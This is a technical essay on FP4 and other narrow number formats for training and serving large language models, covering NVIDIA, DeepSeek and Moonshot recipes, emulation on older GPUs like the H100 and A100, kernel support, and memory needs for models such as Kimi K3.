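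Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. NVIDIA trained it with an NVFP4 recipe for all 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists the parts that stayed in wider formats:

| Part of the model | Format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15% of the network | BF16 | Stability at large scale |
| Weight layers around attention | BF16 | Accuracy of the few attention layers |
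| Layers that predict several tokens ahead | BF16 | Preserves that ability |
| Layers that compress data for the experts | BF16 | Almost no cost in speed |
| Output layers of Mamba blocks (a cheaper substitute for attention) | MXFP8 | Too many values rounded to zero in NVFP4 |
| Embedding layers (which turn tokens into lists of numbers) | BF16 | None given |

Rounding also affected the weight gradients. By the end of Nemotron 3 Super's training, 7% of them were exactly zero, so those weights got no signal from the text. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 after 1 trillion tokens, and the count returned to normal when NVIDIA switched to BF16. NVIDIA also tried moving Nemotron 3 Super to MXFP8 between 19 and 20.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved, but there was no lasting gain in test scores, so NVIDIA kept NVFP4 for the final model.

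Nemotron 3 Ultra is larger, with 550 billion weights and 55 billion active. Training it on 20 trillion tokens took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about nine times as many as the 12-billion-weight test. To measure how much NVFP4 affected the loss, NVIDIA copied the model at three points in training and continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts the average gap in loss between the two formats below 0.4%. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) had reported a gap below 0.6% for a model with 8 billion active weights. The Ultra figure may understate the true gap, since each BF16 copy started from weights already trained in NVFP4. A full second run in BF16 would be a better test but would double the cost of training.

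Ultra's training broke down twice. The first breakdown, at about 8 trillion tokens, happened because NVIDIA had started adding up some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to speed up communication. Rounding removed a small but necessary part of the signal, and returning to FP32 fixed the problem. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second breakdown, at about 16 trillion tokens. It went back to an earlier copy of the model, began shrinking the updates sooner and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 did not prevent the second breakdown, which suggests that NVFP4 was not the cause. NVFP4 could still have been responsible, though, because Anand and Su's late switch to FP32 also failed to undo the damage from earlier rounding.

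NVIDIA reused the Super base model for Nemotron 3.5 Super, which it describes in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). DeepSeek has been more cautious with FP4. Its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports introducing FP4 in post-training, the shorter stage after pretraining. DeepSeek rounds the expert weights to FP4 during this stage so that the model adapts to the rounding before anyone uses it. This saves memory, but DeepSeek notes that multiplying FP4 weights by FP8 activations is no faster on existing chips than using FP8 for both.

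FP4 pretraining works for models with hundreds of billions of weights. The documented cases come from the company that sells the chips, which has a commercial reason to make the format succeed and engineers who know the hardware unusually well. Other developers may use FP4 without saying so publicly.

### MXFP4 and the disagreement over recipes

Results with the coarser MXFP4 vary more. In May 2026, Cim, Arora and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on AMD's MI355X, which multiplies directly in MXFP4 (*Pretraining Large Language Models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*). They moved one multiplication at a time from FP8 to MXFP4 and counted how many more tokens the model needed to reach a fixed level of quality.

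| Multiplications in MXFP4 | Extra tokens compared with FP8 |
|---|---|
| Forward only | 8–9% |
| Forward and activation gradients | 10–11% |
| All three | 26–27% |
| All three, with stochastic rounding or a randomised Hadamard transform | Never reached the target |
| All three, with a fixed Hadamard transform | 8–9% |

Weight gradients caused most of the trouble. Surprisingly, two of NVIDIA's precautions, including a randomized Hadamard transform, made the problem worse, while the same transform without the randomness solved it. Cim and colleagues think randomness adds to an error that is already too large, but they warn that their recipe may not work for other models.

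It may be specific to their setup. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) used both random techniques on a 20-billion-weight MoE model, and training was stable. The paper also addressed oscillation, in which tiny updates to a master weight near 2.5, for example, can flip its rounded value back and forth between 2 and 3. Every 200 steps, the training program checks for weights whose rounded value has moved more than four times as far as the master copy, then sets the master copy to the rounded value.

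With this correction, the model needed 5% more steps than in BF16 to reach the target loss, compared with 20% more without it. These percentages are rough, because the program measured the loss only every 768 steps. The corrected run reached the target one measurement after BF16. At that same measurement, the uncorrected run was only 0.002 above the target, but it took three more measurements to reach it. The runs were also short, at about 2 billion tokens. AMD's MI300X chips lack MXFP4 circuits, so Wang and colleagues simulated the format and reported no speeds.

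Short runs can give misleading comparisons of four-bit training methods. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared recipes on an 8-billion-weight model and a 30-billion-weight MoE model, each trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often led at first. This is a reason to give less weight to Wang and colleagues' finding that uncorrected MXFP4 and NVFP4 runs took equally long to reach the target. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports a comparison in which MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss.

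Agrusa and colleagues combined the best parts of several recipes. Their recipe corrects bias in the gradients with less added noise than stochastic rounding, and it chooses between two possible scales for each block of weights or activations. The final gap in loss from BF16 was under 1.2% for the 8-billion-weight model and under 0.81% for the MoE model, which is 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's earlier recipe. Some layers still need BF16 even with better rounding, because the 8-billion-weight model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer used NVFP4.

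How much a gap of about 1% matters is debatable. Loss falls slowly late in training, so closing a small gap can take a lot of extra computing. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, the model without the oscillation fix was only 0.4% behind BF16 in loss but needed those 20% more steps. But the larger NVIDIA experiments found hardly any difference in test scores. Developers who care most about loss can finish training in BF16, which *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* found reduces the gap.

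### From peak rates to training speed

NVIDIA also measured how fast Llama 3 8B trains on B200 chips. The rates are in trillions of FLOP/s per chip.

| Format | Measured rate | Speed relative to BF16 | Peak relative to BF16 | Share of peak reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | 1 | 1 | 47% |
| FP8 (one scale per tensor) | 1,547 | 1.33 | 2 | 31% |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.59 | 4 | 19% |

Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, helps explain the shortfall. If a fraction *f* of the running time becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

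speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

For FP8, *k* is 2 and the speedup is 1.33, so *f* is about 0.49. For NVFP4, *k* is 4 and the speedup is 1.59, so *f* is also about 0.49. Each format accelerated only about half of the running time. The other half includes attention, normalisation, weight updates, conversion between formats and the layers that stay in BF16.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours in BF16, and a narrower format can speed up 49 of them. FP8 halves those 49 hours, bringing the total to about 75.5. NVFP4 cuts them to a quarter, bringing the total to about 63, so the job runs roughly 20% faster than in FP8. Even an infinitely fast format would leave the other 51 hours, so it could not quite double the speed of BF16. On a B300, where the FP4 peak is six times the BF16 peak, the same calculation makes NVFP4 about 28% faster than FP8.

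The close match between the two estimates of *f* is partly luck. NVIDIA processed four text sequences at a time per chip in NVFP4 but two in BF16 and FP8, because the smaller numbers left more memory free. Larger batches usually keep a chip busier, so some of NVFP4's gain comes from memory savings. However, the NVFP4 run kept four layers in BF16 while the FP8 run kept two, which reduced NVFP4's gain. The formula can also give the same result for half the work running at the full peak ratio as for a larger share running below it. For instance, if the format affected 70% of the time, speedups of about 1.5 for FP8 and 2.1 for NVFP4 on that part would produce the same totals.

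Results on AMD's chips give some support to the 20% lead over FP8. Cim and colleagues measured 20% faster steps with MXFP4 than with FP8, but their model needed 8–9% more tokens with MXFP4, which reduced the overall gain to 9–10%.

NVIDIA reports a much higher speedup for pretraining Llama 3.1 405B, with FP4 running 1.9 times as fast as FP8. Larger models spend more of their time on matrix multiplication, but if FP4 has twice the peak rate of FP8, a speedup of 1.9 would require it to accelerate about 95% of the running time. The 1.9 figure may include the benefit of a newer chip, because NVIDIA labels the inference figure beside it as a same-hardware comparison but not the training figure.

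These measurements imply a much smaller loss for owners of older chips than the peak rates do. If new chips gain 20% by moving from FP8 to FP4, the format change cuts a Hopper chip's relative training output by about a sixth, while the peak rates suggest a cut of half. An A100, which supports neither format, loses about a quarter of its output relative to chips training in FP8 and 37% relative to chips training in NVFP4. Other improvements in newer chips lower the older ones' relative output further.

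Hopper owners can also get some of the benefit of FP4 without FP4 circuits. Zhang and colleagues stored activations and sent them between chips in MXFP4, then converted them to FP8 for multiplication. This reduced the data sent per value from about 1.03 bytes to 0.53. For a 671-billion-weight MoE model, throughput rose by 12.5%, from 1,157 to 1,302 tokens per second per GPU, and peak activation memory fell by 11.8 GB. Training converged as well as it did in FP8. They kept FP8 for communication in the backward pass, where conversion would have taken more time than it saved. Models without experts exchange less data between chips and would probably gain less.

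### The 2024 estimate of seven to eight bits

Before these experiments, *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, 2024) made a theoretical case against 4-bit training. It estimated that pretraining is most efficient at about 7 to 8 bits, assuming that computation rises in proportion to the number of bits. Halving the bits would then allow a model twice as large for the same computation, but rounding makes each weight less useful, as if the model had fewer of them. Below 7 or 8 bits, the loss from rounding outweighed the gain from a larger model. The paper fitted this relationship to small models, with at most 1.7 billion weights.

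Later work weakened both parts of the argument. The usefulness of a 4-bit weight depends heavily on the training recipe. Agrusa and colleagues describe a 2025 method called Quartet, which distinguishes rounding error in the forward multiplication, which has an effect like shrinking the model, from bias in the backward multiplications, which has an effect like training on less data. Better-chosen scales can reduce the rounding error, and unbiased rounding can reduce the bias, without any extra bits.

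Going from 8 bits to 4 was assumed to halve the cost of training, but in NVIDIA's Llama test it cut the running time by only about 16%. Cim and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off on one system and found that 4 bits still beat 8 by 9–10%.

The 4-bit training recipes that work also average more than four bits per value. If 16% of the linear layers stay in BF16, the rest use NVFP4 at 4.5 bits per value, and all the layers are about the same size, the average is around 6.3 bits, not far below the 2024 estimate.

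### How quickly developers adopt new formats

Developers take years to change formats. For *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), the research group Epoch AI searched for the training formats of 837 notable AI models released between 2008 and 2025 and identified 272 of them. It found that some developers were using FP16 and BF16 within two years of each format's introduction, that each reached half of new models by about the third year, and that each became the default within five. Epoch AI projected that FP8 could be the standard by around 2028 and that 4-bit training might follow.

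The sample leaves out many of the most important models because their developers publish few technical details. Epoch AI used a language model to read technical reports and code, then checked 194 results by hand and found 8 errors. A larger set of 570 models showed very similar trends. But the projection for FP8 rests on only two earlier transitions, both to 16-bit formats, which are easier to train in than FP4.

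If the projection is right, Hopper chips will still run the standard training format natively in 2028, six years after their release. But Epoch AI found that the first developers to adopt a format tend to be near the frontier, often in the top tenth by computing power used that year. These developers are likely to move to FP4 first, so Hopper chips would lose value for training at the frontier before they do elsewhere.

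## How older chips run models made for newer formats

An H100 cannot multiply in FP4, but it can run a model whose weights are in FP4, because a program can convert each weight to FP8 or BF16 just before multiplying. This emulation keeps FP4's memory savings, which matter most in decode, but lacks the faster FP4 arithmetic of newer chips, which matters most in prefill and training. The speed also depends heavily on whether anyone has written good software for the older chip.

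### Emulation step by step

To use FP4 weights on a Hopper chip, a program does the following:

1. Store the weights in memory in FP4, two to a byte, along with their scale factors.
2. Read a small tile of weights onto the chip, still in FP4.
3. Expand each 4-bit code to an 8-bit or 16-bit number in the registers, the small, fast storage beside the arithmetic circuits.
4. Multiply on the Tensor Cores in FP8 or BF16, add the result to a running total, and discard the expanded weights.

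The expansion has to happen on the chip. If the program expanded the whole model in memory first, the model would take up as much space as an FP8 or BF16 model and take as long to read.

The program also has to apply the scales, which Blackwell's Tensor Cores apply as they multiply. It can multiply each expanded weight by its scale, or multiply the sum for each block by the block's scale afterwards. The Hopper version of *GC-MoE* (2026), a program for mixture-of-experts models, converts FP4 to FP8 with a few bit operations and applies a scale to each sum of 32 products outside the Tensor Cores.

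### When the conversion is exact

Every FP4 value is also an FP8 value in the E4M3 layout. The table gives the exponent and mantissa bits for the positive values and zero.

| Value | FP4 (E2M1) | FP8 (E4M3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 0 | 0000 000 |
| 0.5 | 00 1 | 0110 000 |
| 1 | 01 0 | 0111 000 |
| 1.5 | 01 1 | 0111 100 |
| 2 | 10 0 | 1000 000 |
| 3 | 10 1 | 1000 100 |
| 4 | 11 0 | 1001 000 |
| 6 | 11 1 | 1001 100 |

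To convert an FP4 value of 1 or more to FP8, the program adds 6 to the exponent field, because the bias is 7 in FP8 and 1 in FP4, and then puts two zeros after the mantissa bit. It has to handle 0 and 0.5 separately. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of direct conversion in their Hopper training software because converting through BF16 is slower.

Applying the block scales can make this conversion inexact. In MXFP4, each scale is a power of two, so applying it changes only the exponent. With a scale of 4, for example, 1.5 becomes 6. E4M3 can represent the result exactly unless it exceeds the format's maximum of 448 or needs steps finer than 2⁻⁹, the spacing near zero. All FP4 values therefore convert exactly with any scale from 2⁻⁸ to 2⁶.

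This range matters when many FP4 blocks have to share one FP8 scale. DeepSeek's FP8 software uses one scale for each 128 × 128 square of weights, which contains 512 MXFP4 blocks. The conversion can be exact if the largest block scale in the square is at most 2¹⁴ (16,384) times the smallest. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek checked the weights of its V4 model and found that the conversion loses nothing. If a block needed a scale of 2⁻⁹, its 0.5 would round to zero and its 1.5 would round to the same number as its 2. But these weights would be tens of thousands of times smaller than the largest weights in the square, so the errors would probably matter little.

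NVFP4 is harder to convert because its scales have mantissas. In the earlier worked example, the scale was 0.5625, so an FP4 value of 3 stood for 1.6875. E4M3 cannot represent that number exactly, since its nearest values are 1.625 and 1.75, but BF16 can. An NVFP4 scale has four significant bits and an FP4 value has two, so their product needs at most six, and BF16 has eight. A Hopper program can therefore run NVFP4 weights exactly in BF16, at half the FP8 rate, or multiply in FP8 and apply the scales afterwards.

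Researchers use the same method on new chips. *Q-PACE* (2026) tested 6-bit MXFP6 numbers on B200s by storing them as E4M3 values, again without rounding, and multiplying them on the 8-bit path.

### What the older chip keeps and what it loses

The next table extends the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights. It gives the theoretical minimum times for one user, assuming the 4-bit model stores every weight in MXFP4.

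| Task | H100 | B200 | B200's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode one token, 8-bit model | 21 ms | 8.8 ms | 2.4× |
| Decode one token, 4-bit model | 11 ms | 4.7 ms | 2.4× |
| Prefill 2,000 tokens, 8-bit model | 141 ms | 56 ms | 2.5× |
| Prefill 2,000 tokens, 4-bit model | 141 ms | 28 ms | 5× |

The 4-bit model's weights take up 37 GB instead of 70 GB, so the H100 and B200 have about half as much to read and decode almost twice as fast. The smaller weights also leave an H100 with 43 GB for users' caches instead of 10 GB. The B200's advantage in decode comes from its memory bandwidth and is the same in both formats. In prefill, the 4-bit model doubles the B200's speed but doesn't speed up the H100.

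The B200's extra gain in prefill requires 4-bit activations as well as 4-bit weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares three versions of an open 375-billion-weight model, all with the same NVFP4 weights. The version with 4-bit activations averaged 0.74 points below the 16-bit original across three tests, while the versions with 8-bit and 16-bit activations showed no meaningful loss. The developers released the 4-bit-activation version anyway because Blackwell could run it faster. A model with 8-bit activations does not get that speedup, so Hopper's disadvantage stays close to what it was in FP8.

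Comparisons between generations can hide differences in number format. NVIDIA advertised the GB200 as 30 times faster than the H200 at inference, but IFP points out that the Blackwell chips in that comparison ran an FP4 model and the Hopper chips ran an FP8 one. IFP divided the advertised speedup by two to correct for this, and made larger adjustments for networking and price.

Older chips lose the FP4 rate in training too, although measured speeds put the loss well below what peak rates suggest.

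### Why the slowdown has a limit

The same approach works for formats that nobody has invented yet. A format with *n* bits has at most 2ⁿ codes, and a programmable chip can translate each code with a lookup table or a few bit operations. If the values fit in a format that the chip supports, each multiplication then takes one native operation. If the values are too long, the program can split them into pieces, multiply every pair of pieces and add the results, as in long multiplication. The arithmetic time is roughly

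(operations × products per multiplication) ÷ native rate + conversion time

An older chip needs one product per multiplication for FP4 weights, and at most *k*² when both numbers are split into *k* pieces. These factors don't grow with the size of the model, so a new format can slow an old chip down by a fixed factor but cannot stop it from doing the calculation.

Emulation can be practical even when it requires many products, as with Rubin's emulated FP64. *EmuGEMM* (2026) describes similar programs for Hopper and Blackwell that use 8-bit integers, which the chips multiply up to 112 times as fast as FP64 numbers. Splitting each FP64 mantissa into eight pieces would require at most 64 products, so emulation could still be faster than the native FP64 circuits.

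The table compares older chips with a B200 running FP4. It shows how much of the B200's advantage in peak arithmetic comes from narrower formats and how much comes from a faster chip.

| Older chip | Format it uses for FP4 weights | B200's total advantage | From narrower formats | From a faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | FP16 | 80× | 4× | 20× |
| A100 | BF16 | 32× | 4× | 8× |
| H100 | FP8 | 5× | 2× | 2.5× |

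Most of the gap between the V100 and A100 and newer chips would exist even if NVIDIA had never introduced FP8 or FP4. Narrower formats matter more on Rubin, whose FP4 rate is 8.75 times its FP16 rate.

### Measured speeds on Hopper and Ampere

Whether a real program comes close to these limits depends on its kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. Marlin, a widely used kernel for 4-bit weights, expands them to 16 bits while more weights arrive from memory. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) puts its speedup over 16-bit weights close to the ideal factor of four for batches of up to 16 to 32. In larger batches, arithmetic becomes the limit and the smaller weights no longer save time.

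A poor conversion kernel can cancel the speed gained from smaller weights. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the RTX A5000, a workstation GPU from the Ampere generation. Storing weights as 4-bit integers (INT4) shrank them from about 16 GiB to 5.7 GiB, but with a simple conversion kernel the model ran slower than in FP16.

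Ampere chips can also run FP4 models on their 8-bit integer circuits. Doubling the FP4 values gives whole numbers (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12), which INT8 can hold exactly. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) applied this idea to an MXFP4-type format on an A100. For batches of at least 1,024 tokens, its kernels were 1.05 to 1.44 times as fast as Marlin and, on the three largest matrices, 1.07 to 1.17 times as fast as NVIDIA's ordinary FP16 routine. These gains are modest, but they come in arithmetic-limited work, where emulation usually helps least.

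The key-value cache is harder to handle than the weights. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (Jian Zhang, 2026) measured the 4-bit cache option in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. On an H200, the kernel behind this option used only 10–19% of the memory bandwidth. In one test, it took 0.669 milliseconds to complete a step that took the best FP8 kernel 0.255 milliseconds, even though the 4-bit cache was little more than half the size of the FP8 cache.

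The H200 can issue about 33 trillion instructions and read 4.8 trillion bytes from memory per second, so a kernel can run about 7 instructions per byte without slowing the reads. The 4-bit kernel used 14.7 instructions per byte and another 4-bit kernel, in vLLM, used 42, and both also wasted time waiting. The limit is higher on chips whose memory is slower relative to their instruction rate, at about 10 instructions per byte on the H100 and A100 and 18 on the A5000. With the same source code, the 4-bit cache was 1.28 to 1.69 times slower than FP8 on the H200 but 1.06 to 1.15 times faster on the A5000.

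Zhang then wrote a kernel that stays within the limit and converts some values while it loads others. It was 1.10 to 1.48 times as fast as the best FP8 kernels, or 1.22 to 1.76 times as fast when it converted the cache to FP8 before multiplying. The smaller cache could allow a speedup of at most 128 ÷ 72, or about 1.78 times. The gain was smaller when the whole model ran. For batches of at least eight, each decode step was 1.12 to 1.64 times as fast on an 8-billion-weight model but only 1.04 to 1.18 times as fast on models with 32 and 72 billion weights.

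A 4-bit cache can also reduce accuracy. Zhang's tests on five models ruled out losses larger than about 3.5 points in ordinary use, but a model with 8 billion weights lost 15 points on inputs of 120,000 tokens. vLLM's default FP8 cache lost about as much.

Results from whole systems make Blackwell look better than IFP's 2025 estimate of near parity in cost for many inference jobs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, compared the cost of serving Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, two trillion-weight models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Each token cost 2.71 to 2.95 times as much on an H200 running INT4 as on a B200 running NVFP4, and 2.45 to 2.74 times as much on a B200 running INT4. With INT4 on both chips, the B200 was therefore only about 10% cheaper than the H200.

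In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · B200 · Precision Comparison*, a B200 produced 1,057 tokens a second in FP4 and 344 in INT4, with each user served at the same speed. The extra FP4 circuits probably don't explain the whole difference, since the two versions also use different kernels. The usual INT4 setup stores weights in 4 bits but multiplies in BF16, which has a quarter of the B200's peak FP4 rate. The loss is smaller on the H200, where BF16 has half the peak FP8 rate. AMD found this unused capacity on its MI325X, an older chip without FP4 support, and wrote new software to run Kimi K2.5 with 8-bit activations. The INT4 results therefore understate what older chips could do with better kernels.

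### The formats that developers choose

Developers often release large models with 4-bit weights, mainly to save memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights, and more than 90% of them are in its experts. During post-training, OpenAI rounded the expert weights to MXFP4. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that this lets the larger model fit on a single 80 GB GPU and the smaller one run in 16 GB of memory. In 16 bits, the larger model would need at least three 80 GB chips. The format therefore made the model easier to run on an A100 or H100, although neither chip supports FP4.

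In August 2025, DeepSeek released its V3.1 model with scales in a format called UE8M0. The name means unsigned, with eight exponent bits and no mantissa, so each scale is a power of two, as in the MX formats. DeepSeek said the format "is designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips," as translated in Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*. Fortune (2025) quoted a similar line from DeepSeek's WeChat post. Jiang noted in *DeepSeek's 'UE8M0 FP8' innovation seen as boost for China's AI self-sufficiency* that DeepSeek did not name a chipmaker.

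The UE8M0 format does not prevent older NVIDIA chips from running a model. Hopper software for DeepSeek's models already used FP32 scales, and FP32 can hold every UE8M0 value exactly. The format mainly lets chipmakers build simpler circuits, because its values are all powers of two, and multiplying by a power of two only requires adding to an exponent.

DeepSeek could reuse its FP8 training software without modification because V4's MXFP4 expert weights convert exactly to FP8. DeepSeek expects that future chips could multiply FP4 by FP8 a third more efficiently than FP8 by FP8. Until then, Hopper has no format disadvantage in most of the model's arithmetic. One part of V4's attention multiplies FP4 by FP4, and Blackwell can use its extra speed there.

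Moonshot chose INT4 for the expert weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model. Its model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, cites lower memory use and roughly twice the generation speed, but gives no hardware reason for choosing INT4 over FP4. *INT4 vs FP4*, a personal blog post, argues that American export controls had left Moonshot and its customers without Blackwell chips. This is plausible, but it is the blogger's inference. When LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving program SGLang, adopted INT4 for its own training software, it cited the format's wider support than FP4 on chips older than Blackwell and the maturity of Marlin's kernels.

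In July 2026, Moonshot switched formats for its next major model, Kimi K3. The model card, *Kimi K3*, says that it uses MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations "for broad hardware compatibility." Moonshot ran some of K3's benchmarks on H20s, so it was still using Hopper chips. Red Hat AI released an FP8 version, *Kimi-K3-FP8-BLOCK* (2026), on the day LMSYS announced support for K3. FP8 suits Hopper's circuits but uses more memory than MXFP4. K3's 2.8 trillion weights would need 20 H200s in FP8 and 11 in MXFP4, not counting caches.

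Most of these developers combined 4-bit weights with wider activations, so their models make little use of Blackwell's FP4 rate. K2-Horizon and the NVFP4 version of Kimi are exceptions, and Hopper will lose more value if other developers follow them.

### Instructions, kernels and the end of support

Older chips also depend on continued work by programmers. NVIDIA changes the instructions that control its Tensor Cores, so a fast kernel for one generation may not run on the next. Hopper's fastest matrix instruction, wgmma, has no equivalent on Ampere, and Blackwell uses a different instruction and a new on-chip memory for running totals. The Hopper version of *GC-MoE* is therefore a separate implementation. Newer chips can also lose instructions. *INT4 vs FP4* notes that Blackwell's Tensor Cores cannot multiply INT4 numbers directly, as Ampere's can.

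Engineers often write the best kernels for the newest chips first. Kimi K3 has an unusual architecture, and none of SGLang's existing expert kernels worked with it. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how its engineers optimised the model on NVIDIA's GB300 systems, raising single-user speed from roughly 45 tokens a second to 113 on the same hardware. NVIDIA provided or helped write the kernels for four of the steps, and supplied one set as compiled machine code, which owners of older chips cannot simply recompile. Some of the other improvements, such as combining many small kernels into one, would also help older chips, but someone would have to adapt and test them.

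Chip owners may also rely on NVIDIA without realizing it. When vLLM uses an FP8 cache on Hopper, it runs the fastest kernel only if it can reach an NVIDIA server. Otherwise it switches to a slower one without an error message. On an H200, Zhang measured a step that took 0.255 milliseconds with the faster kernel and about 0.40 milliseconds with the slower one.

NVIDIA eventually stops supporting each chip. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs, and version 13, released in August 2025, can no longer compile programs for the V100. A V100 still runs everything it ran before, and its owner can keep building programs with CUDA 12. But new versions of NVIDIA's libraries don't support the chip, and other software gradually starts to require those versions. A model like K3 needs recent serving software, so a V100 owner would have to port the new features to an older version of that software.

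Poor or missing software can make a chip obsolete sooner than a lack of circuits for newer formats. FP4 circuits would give an H200 at most twice its peak FP8 rate, but poor software slowed it by more than that in Zhang's test. The 4-bit kernel took 0.669 milliseconds. If it had used memory as efficiently as the FP8 kernel, it would have taken about 0.14 milliseconds, making it nearly five times as fast. When no kernel exists for a new type of layer, the model may not run at all until someone writes one. This delay matters most to companies that need to serve new models immediately, and less to owners content to run last year's models.

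Popular chips are more likely to get the software that new models need because more people have a reason to write it. Zhang described most installed chips as still being Hopper in November 2026. Developers were adapting the FP8 kernels of FlashAttention-4, a recent attention program, for Hopper in vLLM. The V100 has far fewer users who want to run the latest models.

AI tools are reducing the labor this work takes. Zhang, the sole author of the H200 study, used Anthropic's Claude to write code and run experiments. The results still needed careful checking. An early version of the study reported that one H200 could sustain 1.23 to 2.20 times as many requests with the new cache, but stricter tests did not confirm a higher sustained rate. Even so, one researcher with an AI assistant fixed a performance problem in widely used software for an older chip. If this becomes routine, chips will less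 often be retired for lack of programmers. The tools also speed up work on new chips, so they may not narrow the gap between generations.

Kernels are easier to replace than the driver, which connects the operating system to the GPU. After NVIDIA stops updating a driver, an owner can keep a cluster on an old operating system, but security flaws will go unfixed. A commercial cloud provider may find that unacceptable, while someone with a private, isolated cluster could keep using it for years.

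## Memory, interconnect and specialised chips

Software can convert a new model's numbers to a format an older chip supports, but it cannot add memory or speed up the links between chips. An owner can get more memory by using more old chips, but those chips must exchange data, and slow links can leave much of their computing speed unused.

### How many chips a large model needs

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is one of the largest models anyone can download. Its files take up 1,561 GB, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a cloud company's account of running it on H100s. Only 104 billion weights are active for each token, but the chips have to hold all 2.8 trillion because the next token may need different experts.

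Each conversation takes up memory too. In 24 of its 93 layers, K3 stores 576 numbers for every token at two bytes each, which comes to about 27.6 KB per token. The other 69 layers keep a summary that stays the same size however long the conversation gets. LMSYS puts the summary at about 54 MB on each of eight chips, or 432 MB in total. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs

100,000 × 27.6 KB + 432 MB ≈ 3.2 GB

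AI agents often reach this length. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a median input of about 88,000 tokens when recorded sessions of coding agents were replayed on DeepSeek V4. Together, a hundred conversations of 100,000 tokens need 320 GB of memory on top of K3's weights, for a total of 1,881 GB.

| Chip | Memory | Fewest chips for 1,881 GB | Chips in a published K3 setup |
|---|---|---|---|
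| V100 | 32 GB | 59 | – |
| A100 | 80 GB | 24 | – |
| H100 | 80 GB | 24 | 32 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 14 | 32 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 10 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 7 | 8 |

Hyperstack used 32 H100s, and NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, lists 32 H200s. The Blackwell figures come from vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). A standard server with eight B200s has 1,536 GB of memory, which is 25 GB too little to hold even the weights.

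The published setups use more chips than the minimum partly because programs usually split each matrix evenly. K3 has 96 attention heads and an internal width of 7,168, and the largest number that divides both is 32. An owner of H100s therefore cannot split the model this way across 24 chips, and 16 are too few to hold the weights.

Even 32 H100s had little memory left for the token cache. The weights took about 60 GB per chip, although an even share would be under 50 GB, presumably because the program copied some parts of the model to every chip. The program also duplicated the token cache on all 32 chips, so the cluster had room for only 140,352 tokens. The server's advertised context was 1,048,576 tokens, more than seven times what it could hold. LMSYS recovers some of this space in software by giving each chip a different part of the cache, which fits about 7.9 times as many tokens on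 eight chips.

Kimi K2.6 was much easier to run on Hopper than the later K3. Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, lists about 640 GB for the INT4 version of K2.6, which fits in the 1,128 GB of one H200 server. Running K3 takes four H200 servers.

Model designers have also made caches smaller, which helps chips with little memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates a cache of 0.33 MB per token for Llama 3 70B, about 12 times as much as for K3. Even a small model of the older design can need more memory for its cache than for its weights. At 128,000 tokens, Mistral 7B's cache takes up 17.2 GB and its weights 14.6 GB, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

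### What extra memory is worth

It takes four H100s to match one Rubin chip's memory capacity and six to match its memory bandwidth. A large group of old chips can have plenty of total bandwidth, but getting them to work together is difficult. The 32 H100s that ran K3 can together read 107 TB a second, compared with 64 TB a second for eight B300s.

Comparing two Blackwell racks gives an idea of what memory capacity alone is worth. The GB300 has 50% more memory per chip than the GB200, with the same bandwidth and domain size. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research* reports that the GB300 delivered 2.31 times the GB200's performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro at medium speeds, despite costing 20% more per chip. SemiAnalysis credits the extra memory, which allowed a more efficient setup, though the GB300's faster FP4 arithmetic may also have helped.

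Memory matters especially for agents, because an agent sends its whole history again at every step. If the server still has that history cached, it can skip most of the prefill. In the AgentX tests of DeepSeek V4, a B300 server with 384 sessions read 91% of the earlier tokens from the chips' own memory. A B200 server with about half as many sessions read only 73% from the chips' own memory and fetched nearly 20% from slower memory elsewhere in the server.

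Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 could compete with the B200 on performance per dollar when it served few sessions. With many sessions, its caches overflowed into slower memory, and users had to wait unreasonably long.

### Why fast links matter for large models

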